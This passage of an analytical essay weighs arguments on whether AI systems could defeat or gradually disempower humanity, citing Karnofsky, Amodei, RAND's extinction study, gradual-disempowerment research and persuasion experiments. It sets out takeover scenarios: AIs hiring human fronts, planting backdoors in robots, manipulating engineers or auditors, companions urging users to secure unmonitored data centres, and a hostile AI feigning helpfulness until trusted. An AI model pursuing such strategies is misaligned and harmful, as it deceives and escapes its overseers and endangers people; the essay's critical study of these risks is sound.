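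The comparison with people on another planet is useful because people can clearly write software, run businesses and design weapons, which lets the reader focus on what they could achieve from a distance. But AIs would run on machines that people own, maintain and could in principle switch off, whereas people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations and be out of our reach. AIs could also operate robots on Earth, which would give them an advantage.

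Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, uses a similar analogy set on Earth. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from one of his earlier essays. He means an AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can use anything a remote worker could use. Its developer could run millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

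Amodei asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who has to report on 50 million such people, who have appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out this passage as one of the essay's main warnings. Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He is mainly uncertain about whether it would choose to.

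Amodei's imagined country has both of the advantages that Karnofsky considered separately, since its citizens are numerous and each is far more capable than any human. Someone could find this scenario frightening and still doubt that 50 million people of ordinary ability would be a match for the other 8 billion. The scenario therefore supports Karnofsky's conclusion about AI in general more than his claim that human-level ability is enough.

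Running 50 million copies at 10^14 FLOP per second each would also take more than 40 times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had for running models in 2025. If the copies thought ten times as fast as people, they would need ten times that much. No company could supply that much with 2025 technology, but a few years of growth at recent rates would provide it.

### Why research would decide the outcome

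By July 2025, Karnofsky was putting much more weight on AIs' ability to do research and development. He told 80,000 Hours that the winner of a long conflict depends partly on who starts with more resources and partly on who is defending, and that humans would have both advantages over AIs. But a side with much better technology can overcome those advantages, as when a few attackers have guns and the defenders have none. He could not think of much else that would let AIs win, so he concluded that research and development would be their best chance.

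He called research the human superpower. People are neither very strong nor very fast, and he thinks they rule over other animals because they invent things. Research also benefits more from extra workers than many activities do. A million more scientists would speed up a field a good deal, but he doubts that a million more persuasion experts would change many votes.

This makes the 2022 argument narrower and easier to test. Karnofsky finds it very hard to imagine AIs taking over if they cannot do research as well as a good human team, even when people organise them into groups and give them every help. He thought the AIs of July 2025 still could not do this. He thinks the danger begins when each AI can match a human's abilities and AIs are also cheaper, faster and more numerous than humans. Hundreds of millions of copies that could write code but not invent anything would be much less of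 a threat.

Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, because they duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as many researchers would make research only about 30 times faster. The world has about 10 million human researchers, so 300 million copies would be 30 times as many, and the same formula gives a speed-up of about 13. A group of 160,000 copies would add less than 2% to the world's researchers. But they would outnumber the staff of the frontier AI companies by about 16 to 1, so they could make the most difference by working on AI itself.

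Discoveries also become harder as a field matures. Wiblin raised this objection with Karnofsky, noting that the number of researchers has grown enormously over the past 50 years while progress seems, if anything, to have slowed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 just to keep technology advancing at a steady rate. Karnofsky agrees that discoveries get harder, saying that Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down a slope but physicists today need giant particle colliders. He expects AI to add enough researchers to outweigh this difficulty.

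His 300 million copies would not be enough on their own to fit a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that time, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The copies would increase effort 30-fold, and the rest would have to come from continued growth in their number or ability. At 25-fold a year, the remaining growth would take about two years.

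Whether AI research would speed up that much is one of the main disagreements. Karnofsky imagines an AI company that suddenly hires a million copies of its best few dozen researchers but gets no new chips. Sceptics say little would change, since the company could run no more experiments than before. Karnofsky replies that AI companies pay enormous sums for a single top researcher, which would make no sense if chips were all that held them back. A company in this position would also look for improvements that need less computing. He sees a 50% chance that, within six to 12 months of AIs matching human AI researchers, the field would make as much progress as it previously made in several years.

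The salaries show that companies expect one more excellent researcher to help, but the millionth might add nothing once the company had run out of chips for experiments. An even chance seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about this. Even if AI research did not speed up at all, Karnofsky would worry about AIs that designed weapons or robots.

Superior technology does not guarantee victory either. American forces had far better weapons than the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021. AIs would also have to get their weapons built, which might be difficult without bodies.

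### AIs without bodies

AIs could get much of what they lack by hiring people. They could sign contracts electronically and pay by bank transfer. In Karnofsky's scenario, they give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. The resulting "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not notice anything odd about it. Some helpers might not know who they were working for. Others might act under threat, or because the AIs had promised to treat them well after taking over.

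Amodei similarly argues that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. He says AIs could also take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design better robots. Karnofsky adds that AIs might get people to build robots with hidden back doors, which the AIs could later use to take control.

These replies are convincing about how AIs could start to act in the physical world, but they don't show that AIs could manage without people. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. Its chips come from a small number of factories, which depend on mines, chemical plants and specialised toolmakers in many countries, and people run all of them. AIs that killed or scattered those people would soon lose the hardware they run on.

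Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs might hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. That would be impossible with 2025 chips for the population he describes. At 10^14 FLOP per second each, 300 million copies would need about 125 million H100s. At up to 700 watts each, these would draw nearly 90 gigawatts before any cooling, about the output of 90 large nuclear reactors. Running the AIs much more efficiently would reduce these needs, but until then AIs on that scale would depend on a power grid that somebody has to maintain.

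The AIs would no longer depend on people if robots could do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", though improving quickly. They accept that humans would have to help build the first capable robots, so they expect growth to be fairly gradual at first. AIs could do the design work and manage the human builders.

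They offer two rough estimates of the growth that might follow. A new factory or power station usually takes one to three years to build, and if automated factories were used mostly to build more factories, their number might double every two and a half years. The second estimate assumes a $100,000 robot that works almost round the clock and replaces $250,000 of human labour a year. It would pay for itself in less than six months, and if its owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year. They think growth could eventually be much faster, and note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

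Suppose the world starts with 100,000 humanoid robots, the total they assume manufacturers had made by 2025. A billion robots, each working five times as many hours as a person, could supply as much labour as 5 billion people. Reaching a billion would take about 13 doublings, or between seven and 33 years at the two rates. But AIs would not need to replace everyone. If 10 million robots (an invented figure) could look after the power stations, chip factories and data centres, seven doublings would be enough, taking between three and 17 years.

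Both estimates are crude because they treat all physical work as equally easy to automate, and the most advanced chip factories may well be among the last places where robots could replace people. But AIs would not have to build this robot workforce in secret, since companies would want it for their own reasons. Until it existed, AIs that meant to survive would need millions of people alive and working. An engineered plague would therefore be a self-defeating first move, but this would not rule out a takeover that kept those people working under guard.

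## Manipulation, gradual loss of control and literal defeat

AIs that still needed millions of human workers would have good reason to win people over instead of fighting them. Karnofsky nevertheless left subtle manipulation out of his definition of defeat, and he would probably still be working on global poverty if such harms were the worst AI could do. He gives two reasons on Cold Takes: people easily waste effort preparing for problems that never come or that come in an unexpected form, and civilisation has survived very large shocks. The second reason is more open to doubt.

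### How much can civilisation absorb?

Karnofsky takes part of this argument from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. Civilisation is thousands of years old, so natural events that could end it must be rare. If they had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, civilisation would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years.

The record is much shorter for dangers that people have created themselves. The first nuclear weapons were built about 80 years ago. Even with a 1% chance of collapse each year, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving until now, so it may have survived the Cold War partly by luck.

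Governments needed people to recover from past shocks. After 1945, for example, ruined countries needed workers to rebuild factories and taxpayers to fund the state, so their governments had to keep people fed and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even history's worst regimes relied on people to run them, which left people some influence, and that these regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

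Neither a flood of fake photographs nor a deep recession would end that dependence, so Karnofsky's confidence seems justified for harms like these, terrible as they might be. Unemployment is a harder case. Past slumps ended when employers wanted workers again, but if AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, employers might never want them again. Extreme unemployment, one of Karnofsky's lesser harms, could therefore become a permanent loss of control.

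### Three roles for manipulation

Manipulation can be harmful in itself. A chatbot might talk a pensioner out of her savings, or convince voters that a candidate has died. Both are serious, but society can still respond, because the police can investigate the fraud and newspapers can correct the false report.

Manipulation can also be a means to literal defeat, since the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario rely on human allies. An AI would need only a few people in the right positions. An engineer with access to a data centre, or an auditor who checks whether the AI is safe, might be more useful to it than a million voters.

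Manipulation could disempower people without any attack. If most people got their news, advice and friendship from AI systems, their opinions might gradually shift towards the views those systems promoted. They would still vote, but voting would no longer give them control over their future.

Average shifts in opinion are a reasonable guide to the damage propaganda could do. But recruitment depends on the few people who respond most strongly, and gradual loss of control depends on years of conversation, so average shifts predict both poorly.

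### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations in total. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

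Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

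| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

By the researchers' estimates, none of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

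The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

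Most of the effect had disappeared when 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points over the human persuaders could still decide a close election, but a single conversation seems to change most people's minds only briefly.

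### Do votes and behaviour move?

A year before these results, Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that people overrated the danger of AI persuading strangers. He doubted that extra persuaders would achieve much, because campaigns already spend enormous sums and barely change anyone's vote. He knew of studies in which AI had greatly shifted opinions, but thought they mostly covered subjects that people had never considered and would not act on. He expected effects on behaviour to be tiny.

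The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and an AI tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger gifts from those who did.

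In an earlier, separate project, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, talking to an AI about the petition made people almost 20 percentage points more likely to sign.

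The methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to focus on facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, though still by 16 points. An AI's success in debate is therefore weak evidence of how well it can get people to act.

These results contradict Karnofsky's general claim that effects on behaviour are tiny. They are weaker evidence against his claim about votes, which neither project measured. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than switching parties, and the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later.

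The experiments also support part of his reasoning. He doubted that extra intelligence would let an AI find brilliant messages that "hack" people's brains, and the AI had an advantage over the debaters because it supplied more information. But a large population of AIs could supply large amounts of information very cheaply. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and talked to one person at a time, whereas an AI company can run millions of conversations at once.

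Getting anyone to listen may be harder. The researchers paid participants for their time, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone. A company whose chatbot people already consult every week would have much less trouble.

Recruiting strangers to help with a takeover would also be difficult because some of them might report the AI. Suppose it approached 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed to do something illegal for it. It would have 100 helpers, which might be enough. But if one in 1,000 told the police, there would be 10,000 reports. Both rates are invented, but they illustrate why an AI that needed secrecy would have to know whom to ask.

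### Relationships with AI companions

Karnofsky finds AI companions, which would know their users well, much more worrying than AIs that persuade strangers. He thinks people care more about their relationships than their beliefs. He asked what would happen if 1% or 10% of the population had a companion to which they were totally loyal. Such a companion might tell its user that the world was denying the two of them their freedom, and that they had a right to data centres nobody monitored. Wiblin had in mind fairly innocuous favours, but Karnofsky answered that people have believed wild things and committed violence when those they cared about approved.

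He also expects AI companions to do ordinary harm. He calls one designed to listen well and flatter its user "a kind of junk food for relationships", which might make people less likely to end up with a family.

The persuasion experiments are limited evidence here because they paired strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective, and that nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations with AI would sustain or compound their persuasive effects. Karnofsky's fear is plausible, but it is based on what people do for human friends, and someone who uses an AI companion for comfort might well refuse to commit a crime for it.

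### Losing without a battle

AI companions could weaken people's control over society even if none of them asked for a data centre. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early account of how humanity could lose without the kind of attack most people imagine, in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought that story was probably wrong.

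Christiano describes two developments. In the first, AI makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and this slowly leads to catastrophe. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce recorded crime, and the AI might succeed by discouraging victims from coming forward, so that the statistics improved even as the streets became more dangerous. If this happened throughout business and government, people would know less and less about what was really going on. In the second development, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which can end in a sudden breakdown.

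He later explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to reverse the process. He imagined them delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to go back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI sought power. In their account, voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons institutions serve people, but the fact that institutions need people to function is less visible and may be more important.

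In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, most of those wages would disappear, and companies would increasingly sell to whoever still had money, including businesses run by AI.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler who needs productive taxpayers has a reason to educate them, and one who orders troops to fire on a crowd knows they may refuse. If AI companies paid the taxes and AI systems did the policing, both constraints would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and so have less need to listen to their citizens.

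Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed in it would usually die out, because ideologies have needed people to spread them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did.

Competition would push institutions to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted the result. A firm that kept human managers might lose its customers to one that did not, and a country that kept human commanders might fear losing a war. Using one institution to correct another could also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer needed them.

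In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford food, and humanity could die out without anyone attacking it.

The historical comparisons support the milder outcome better. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out very powerful. This suggests that owning shares in AI companies might not protect people's influence, but the aristocrats did not starve. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large new source of government income. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay tax, and every country so far has needed at least one of the two.

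### Would people let it happen?

A society facing these changes would probably fight over them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving this out. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, and that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks their conflicts could stop or reverse a trend.

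Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, predictions of mass unemployment could provoke a revolt years before the jobs disappeared. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

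The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition and propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of important decisions. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that police with advanced AI could stop protests before they spread. But they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be, even though their conclusion depends heavily on it.

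The outcome also depends on when people resist. A general strike loses almost all its power as a threat once the economy no longer needs workers. Jedlička's point about expectations is therefore the most reassuring part of his argument, since it gives people a reason to act early. But an early conflict could itself do great damage.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from within the AI safety community, also suggests that people could respond to the problems as they emerged. Its rough guess is that such risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI was aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

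But people might have little time to respond. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, points out that "gradual" means slower than a sudden takeover, and the process could still take only a handful of years.

In a discussion of that essay, one of the paper's co-authors argued that people might lose control even if a fully aligned AI represented each of them. If several states were in an arms race, their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also find cleverer ways to commit their own side to threats, which would make a settlement harder. The co-author was unsure which would happen and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, so a confident estimate in either direction seems premature.

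### Warning signs, reversal and motive

Signs of a coming attack could include AIs concealing their work, acquiring servers nobody monitors or cultivating people with access to weapons. Gradual disempowerment would show up in more ordinary measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking workers' share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Rising wages alone would not reassure them, because in a simple model they present, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

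An AI's preparation for an attack could look just like a gradual handover of control. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing but be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of so much that it could no longer lose. An AI's good behaviour therefore wouldn't rule out either danger. Measuring how much authority people have handed over would help against both.

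Literal defeat would be harder to recover from than handing decisions to AI. People held under guard by AIs would have no obvious way to regain control, but a hospital that lets AI plan its treatments can go back to using doctors as long as doctors are still available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic means of restoring it.

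The option of going back to human workers could disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will replace, even before it does. Countries could keep training people for work that AI does better, but this would be expensive, and they would have to continue for as long as they wanted the option.

Literal defeat, in Karnofsky's sense, also requires AIs that try to win, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. If there is only a 1% chance that AIs would ever try to overthrow humanity, the chance of defeat by attack must be below 1%, but this does not limit the chance of a gradual loss of control. Someone confident that AIs will never seek power has a good answer to Karnofsky but still needs a separate one for Kulveit and colleagues. Making each AI obey its owner would not be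 enough if the owners were companies and governments that no longer needed anyone else.

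## The view that humanity would be too hard to defeat

Some sceptics accept that an AI might turn against people but doubt that it could win. The most detailed version of their case comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They concluded that an AI would find it immensely hard to kill everyone, but they could not rule it out.

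### RAND's three scenarios

The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". As Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they then tried to refute it by working out in detail how an AI might kill every human. They did not ask whether an AI would want to, and they did not count a global catastrophe or societal collapse that left survivors.

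This is the kind of falsifiable claim that Khlaaf asks for, since one convincing scenario would refute it. But the word "conclusively" makes it easy to defend, because even a scenario with a 30% chance of killing everyone would not refute it. The team also looked at only three threats, so even a clear result for all three would not rule out others.

The first threat was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the team thought AI might cause one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with either political disinformation or false technical data. Or, if safeguards had weakened, an AI could take control of the weapons itself.

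RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction, mainly because of the limits of the weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer says that they could not directly hit a population as large and scattered as ours, that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there are too few of them to irradiate all usable farmland. A nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive it.

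Whether an AI could start such a war is a separate matter. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, RAND considered this impossible "at present" because of strict safeguards, but said that could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions. Khlaaf told CNN, in the report Scripps News carried, that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She gave the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities and had to enter on a USB drive. But an AI that could trick an employee into plugging in a drive would not need an internet connection.

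The team was least sure about pathogens. Vermeer points out that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. He and his colleagues thought that a combination of pathogens could probably bring the death rate close to 100%, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

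The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, according to Vermeer, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It is the most certain of the three routes to extinction but has the weakest link to AI, since the team said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

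### What an AI would need

RAND identified four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail. He also finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

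The first requirement is easier to meet if a person supplies the objective. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) calls the deliberate design of a malevolent AI the strongest argument against those who dismiss the danger. He argues that developers might eliminate every way of creating a dangerous AI by accident and still have no defense against someone who built one on purpose. However, that would be misuse, which Karnofsky's thesis does not cover.

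Soares disputes that an AI would have to intend extinction, since his hypothetical AI, whose only goal is to get more computers, would kill people as a side effect. Bostrom made the same point in 2003 with an imaginary AI that only aims to make paper clips and ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. RAND's claim that extinction could not happen by accident holds for the three scenarios it studied, because each requires somebody to pursue the last survivors or secretly manufacture enormous quantities of gas. The claim does not obviously hold for an AI that already controlled most of the world's industry and kept expanding it.

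The fourth requirement is currently the hardest to meet. The Sociable quotes the team's view that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would therefore stop working when it needed to start searching for survivors.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to reach

Vermeer's main reason for optimism is that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for an AI to kill them all. A simple formula shows how much dispersal matters in a pandemic:

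survivors = population × (1 − share of people infected × share of the infected who die)

If a disease infected 99.9% of a population of 8.3 billion and killed 99.99% of those it infected, about 9 million people would survive, including 8.3 million who were never infected. Those 8.3 million would still be alive even if the disease killed everyone it infected. The infection rate is invented, but it illustrates why a deadlier disease would do little to reduce the number of survivors. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in about 1.7 million.

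People would also change their behavior as it became clear that a disease was ending the species. Governments would close borders and remote communities would turn visitors away, so the infection rate would fall. An AI could not prevent this just by being cleverer about the disease, and would have to go to where the survivors were.

RAND recognised two weaknesses in this argument. An attacker could combine methods, so that each had to kill only the people the others had missed. The survivors might also die out later. A few thousand people without hospitals, power or trade would be much more vulnerable to drought or epidemics, and the team thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people remained to rebuild.

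Living on every continent helps protect humanity against threats that have to spread from person to person or hit one city at a time. It helps much less against changes to the air or climate that affect everyone, which is why geoengineering came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the distant past includes cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now.

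### Defeat requires fewer deaths than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength to convince people that resistance is pointless. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. Once an AI was in control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace it chose.

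If the whole world gave up at the same ratio of deaths to population as the Netherlands did after the bombing of Rotterdam, it would surrender after about a million deaths. But Rotterdam is a favourable example for the view that people would surrender early. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, more than a tenth of its population, and did not surrender. When the Dutch surrendered, their army had already been fighting an invader on its own soil for several days, and they could reasonably expect most people to live through an occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to stop fighting.

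One reader of the reply complained that it unfairly changed the standard, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction. This is a fair defence of the report, but it also means the report cannot settle Karnofsky's question, since he counts humanity as defeated if AIs hold everyone captive. RAND's fourth requirement then largely disappears, because AIs that kept people working under guard would still have human maintainers. The AIs could aim for control or safety from interference, and would not need to track down every islander.

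Sceptics can adapt the dispersal argument to captivity, though, because holding a scattered population takes many guards. James Quinlivan, also of RAND, popularised a rule of thumb in the 1990s that a force trying to stabilise a hostile country needs about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the whole world, that would be about 166 million soldiers or police. AIs could manage with fewer guards by using cameras and drones, or by recruiting people to police each other, as many occupiers have done. They could also threaten to cut off electricity and food if they already managed the supply. Judging by this figure, a takeover by force would still be extremely difficult without many robots or many collaborators.

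In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raised the possibility that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It thought the benefits of robots would usually outweigh the risks, and that existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could help if people applied it properly. Deliveries have so far been slower than promised. CNN noted that Elon Musk had repeatedly missed his own schedule for selling Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing.

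### Which AI did RAND have in mind?

RAND asked about an AI with any tools "hypothetically at its disposal", but its scenarios involve a less formidable AI that uses kinds of weapons people already understand. In the pathogen scenario, according to Gulf News, the team still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out the attack. An AI acting for itself would need either human helpers or generally capable robots, which do not exist yet.

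The Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves. Another reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the first step should be to name a strategy RAND had missed. The same dispute divides Yudkowsky and Soares from their critics, and neither side has found a way to settle it.

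Karnofsky expects that if AIs win, they will do so by inventing better technology than their opponents have, but RAND's analysis covers known weapons. It is good evidence that a hostile AI with today's technology would struggle to kill everyone, and much weaker evidence about what hundreds of millions of AI researchers could do in ten years.

### Why capable AI might have little power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI would overpower people for a different reason. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they separate an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. An AI might design an excellent factory but have no power to build it, because nobody has given it money, land or builders. They think people can keep control over how much power AI gets, even as it becomes more capable.

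They also point out that people owe their power to technology, not to having better brains than their prehistoric ancestors. AI is another such technology, so a hostile AI would face people who had AI on their side. Karnofsky excludes this by assuming that nearly all AIs are hostile, which is one reason his conclusion is much more alarming than theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. Researchers may improve the underlying methods quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and workers and institutions must change how they operate. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and the large benefits came only after they redesigned their buildings and production lines. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

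An AI would have to acquire power before it could use it to defeat humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put an AI in charge of something critical until it had worked reliably on less important things. An AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world to make paper clips would have failed at much smaller jobs first.

Expanding an AI's responsibilities slowly and carefully is a strong defence against a hostile AI that is also incompetent. It is a weaker defence against Karnofsky's patient AI, which would pass every test and be content to gain responsibilities slowly. Slow adoption would still give researchers more time to detect its plans.

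Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025) that people have taken up AI much faster than the essay implies, often using it at work before any institution has approved it. Even if others adopt AI slowly, the company that develops an AI can use it the same day, and doesn't need a regulator's permission to have the AI write code or design experiments. If Karnofsky is right that the danger begins with AI that automates AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and factories would do little to delay the danger, though it would delay the point at which AIs had the physical economy they needed to survive without people.

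### From a design to a working pathogen

Biology is a good test of how far physical obstacles limit an intelligent attacker. Xing, the machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that making a virus is like building a Lego model without the instructions. The order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. He said that if a good design were enough, designing drugs would be very easy.

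RAND described a similarly long process, in which an AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy a pathogen, and then go after the survivors. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, makes the objection more general. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, he says that doomsday scenarios all involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster.

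An AI's chance of defeating humanity depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack has six stages and the AI has a 70% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all six is about 12%. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be above 70%. But the attempts would not be independent, because a failed attack would alert the authorities, who would guard laboratories and suppliers more closely and start looking for whoever was responsible. A long chain of steps therefore protects people as long as they notice the failures.

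Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who used to work at MIRI, thinks an AI could get around the practical difficulty by getting someone else to do the physical work. Many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking one of them into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that an AI might work in an automated laboratory with no people in it.

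Both replies address the AI's lack of a body better than Xing's point about trial and error. A scientist who followed an AI's instructions would still run into most of the failures that scientists have now, and would want to know why the work was worth continuing. An automated laboratory would allow more attempts, but it would need supplies, and its owner would probably notice what it was making. Researchers have run a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Trials like this provide more direct evidence about Xing's claim than either scenario does.

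### Karnofsky's doubts about plagues and hacking

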